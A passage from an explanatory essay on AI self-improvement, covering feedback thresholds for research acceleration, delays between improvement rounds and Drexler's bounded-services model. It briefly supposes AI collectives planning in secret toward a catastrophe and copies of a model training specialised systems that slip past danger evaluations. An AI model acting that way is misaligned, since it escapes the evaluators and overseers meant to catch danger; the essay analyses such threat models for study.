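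Here $r$ is the return to research, the ratio they put at about 1. $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $c$ is the 6.5 points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. With these values, $e$ has to exceed about 0.15, which means a model one point better would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

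They then made a rough estimate of $e$. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 had shown no clear benefit. If all of the fourfold gain came over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think four times is very likely an overestimate, and research as a whole gains less than people's productivity does. They conclude that feedback isn't currently strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

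The 9% is an average, however, so the recent figure could be higher. If productivity had risen to 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points and then to four times over the last six, each of those last six points would have added about 18%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore somewhat reassuring about the past year and a half, but much less so about the next year and a half.

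The estimate of $r$ is uncertain too. It uses data from before companies ran many coding agents. If research effort has since grown much faster than algorithms have improved, $r$ is below 1 and the threshold is higher. Other estimates put algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, which would raise $r$ and lower the threshold.

An acceleration could also stop soon after it began. If AI can improve only some parts of training, the other parts soon take up most of the resources and limit any further gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect such brief accelerations because AI helps most where results are easy to check, as in making software run faster. It might help much less with new model designs. The resulting models could be excellent at programming and mathematics but hardly better at judging people or planning in secret, so they might still lack the abilities a collective needed to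 cause a particular catastrophe.

Even strong feedback takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research it leads to, since somebody has to train, evaluate and deploy each new system. If this takes three months, only four rounds of improvement can happen a year, however many copies work on each. The delay gives people a chance to notice and intervene, but a single round could be enough if the next model has the one ability that the copies lacked.

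### Research by many bounded services

AI research could lead to a large collection of AI services instead of one general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people could get superintelligent capabilities from such a collection. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources.

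Drexler treats AI research as a set of such tasks. One service might prepare data, another suggest changes to a training method, and a third test the results. As developers automate more of these tasks, they can produce new services faster, including better ones for AI research. AI technology then improves itself without any system rewriting its own code or pursuing long-term goals. Eventually, the services could cover every kind of work, including the development of services nobody has thought of.

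Bostrom's collective overcomes its limits by building a more capable mind, whereas Drexler's could add the missing ability as another service. Drexler's route is most convincing when the ability is narrow. For example, copies that are poor at predicting protein shapes could train a specialised program to do it. The route is less convincing for the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked, because deciding that a whole line of research has failed requires a view of the entire project, which makes it hard to turn into a bounded task.

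People could keep making those decisions, which Drexler thought would make advanced AI easier to control. At Anthropic, people still supervise the work that Claude leads, but the agents are instances of one general model working on increasingly long tasks. This suggests that companies find broad agents more useful than Drexler expected.

His model also makes it easier to see how testing could miss a danger. A general AI system could stay below a danger threshold, for example at finding security flaws, while its copies trained a specialised system well above it. An evaluator would have to test the systems the copies built as well as the copies themselves.
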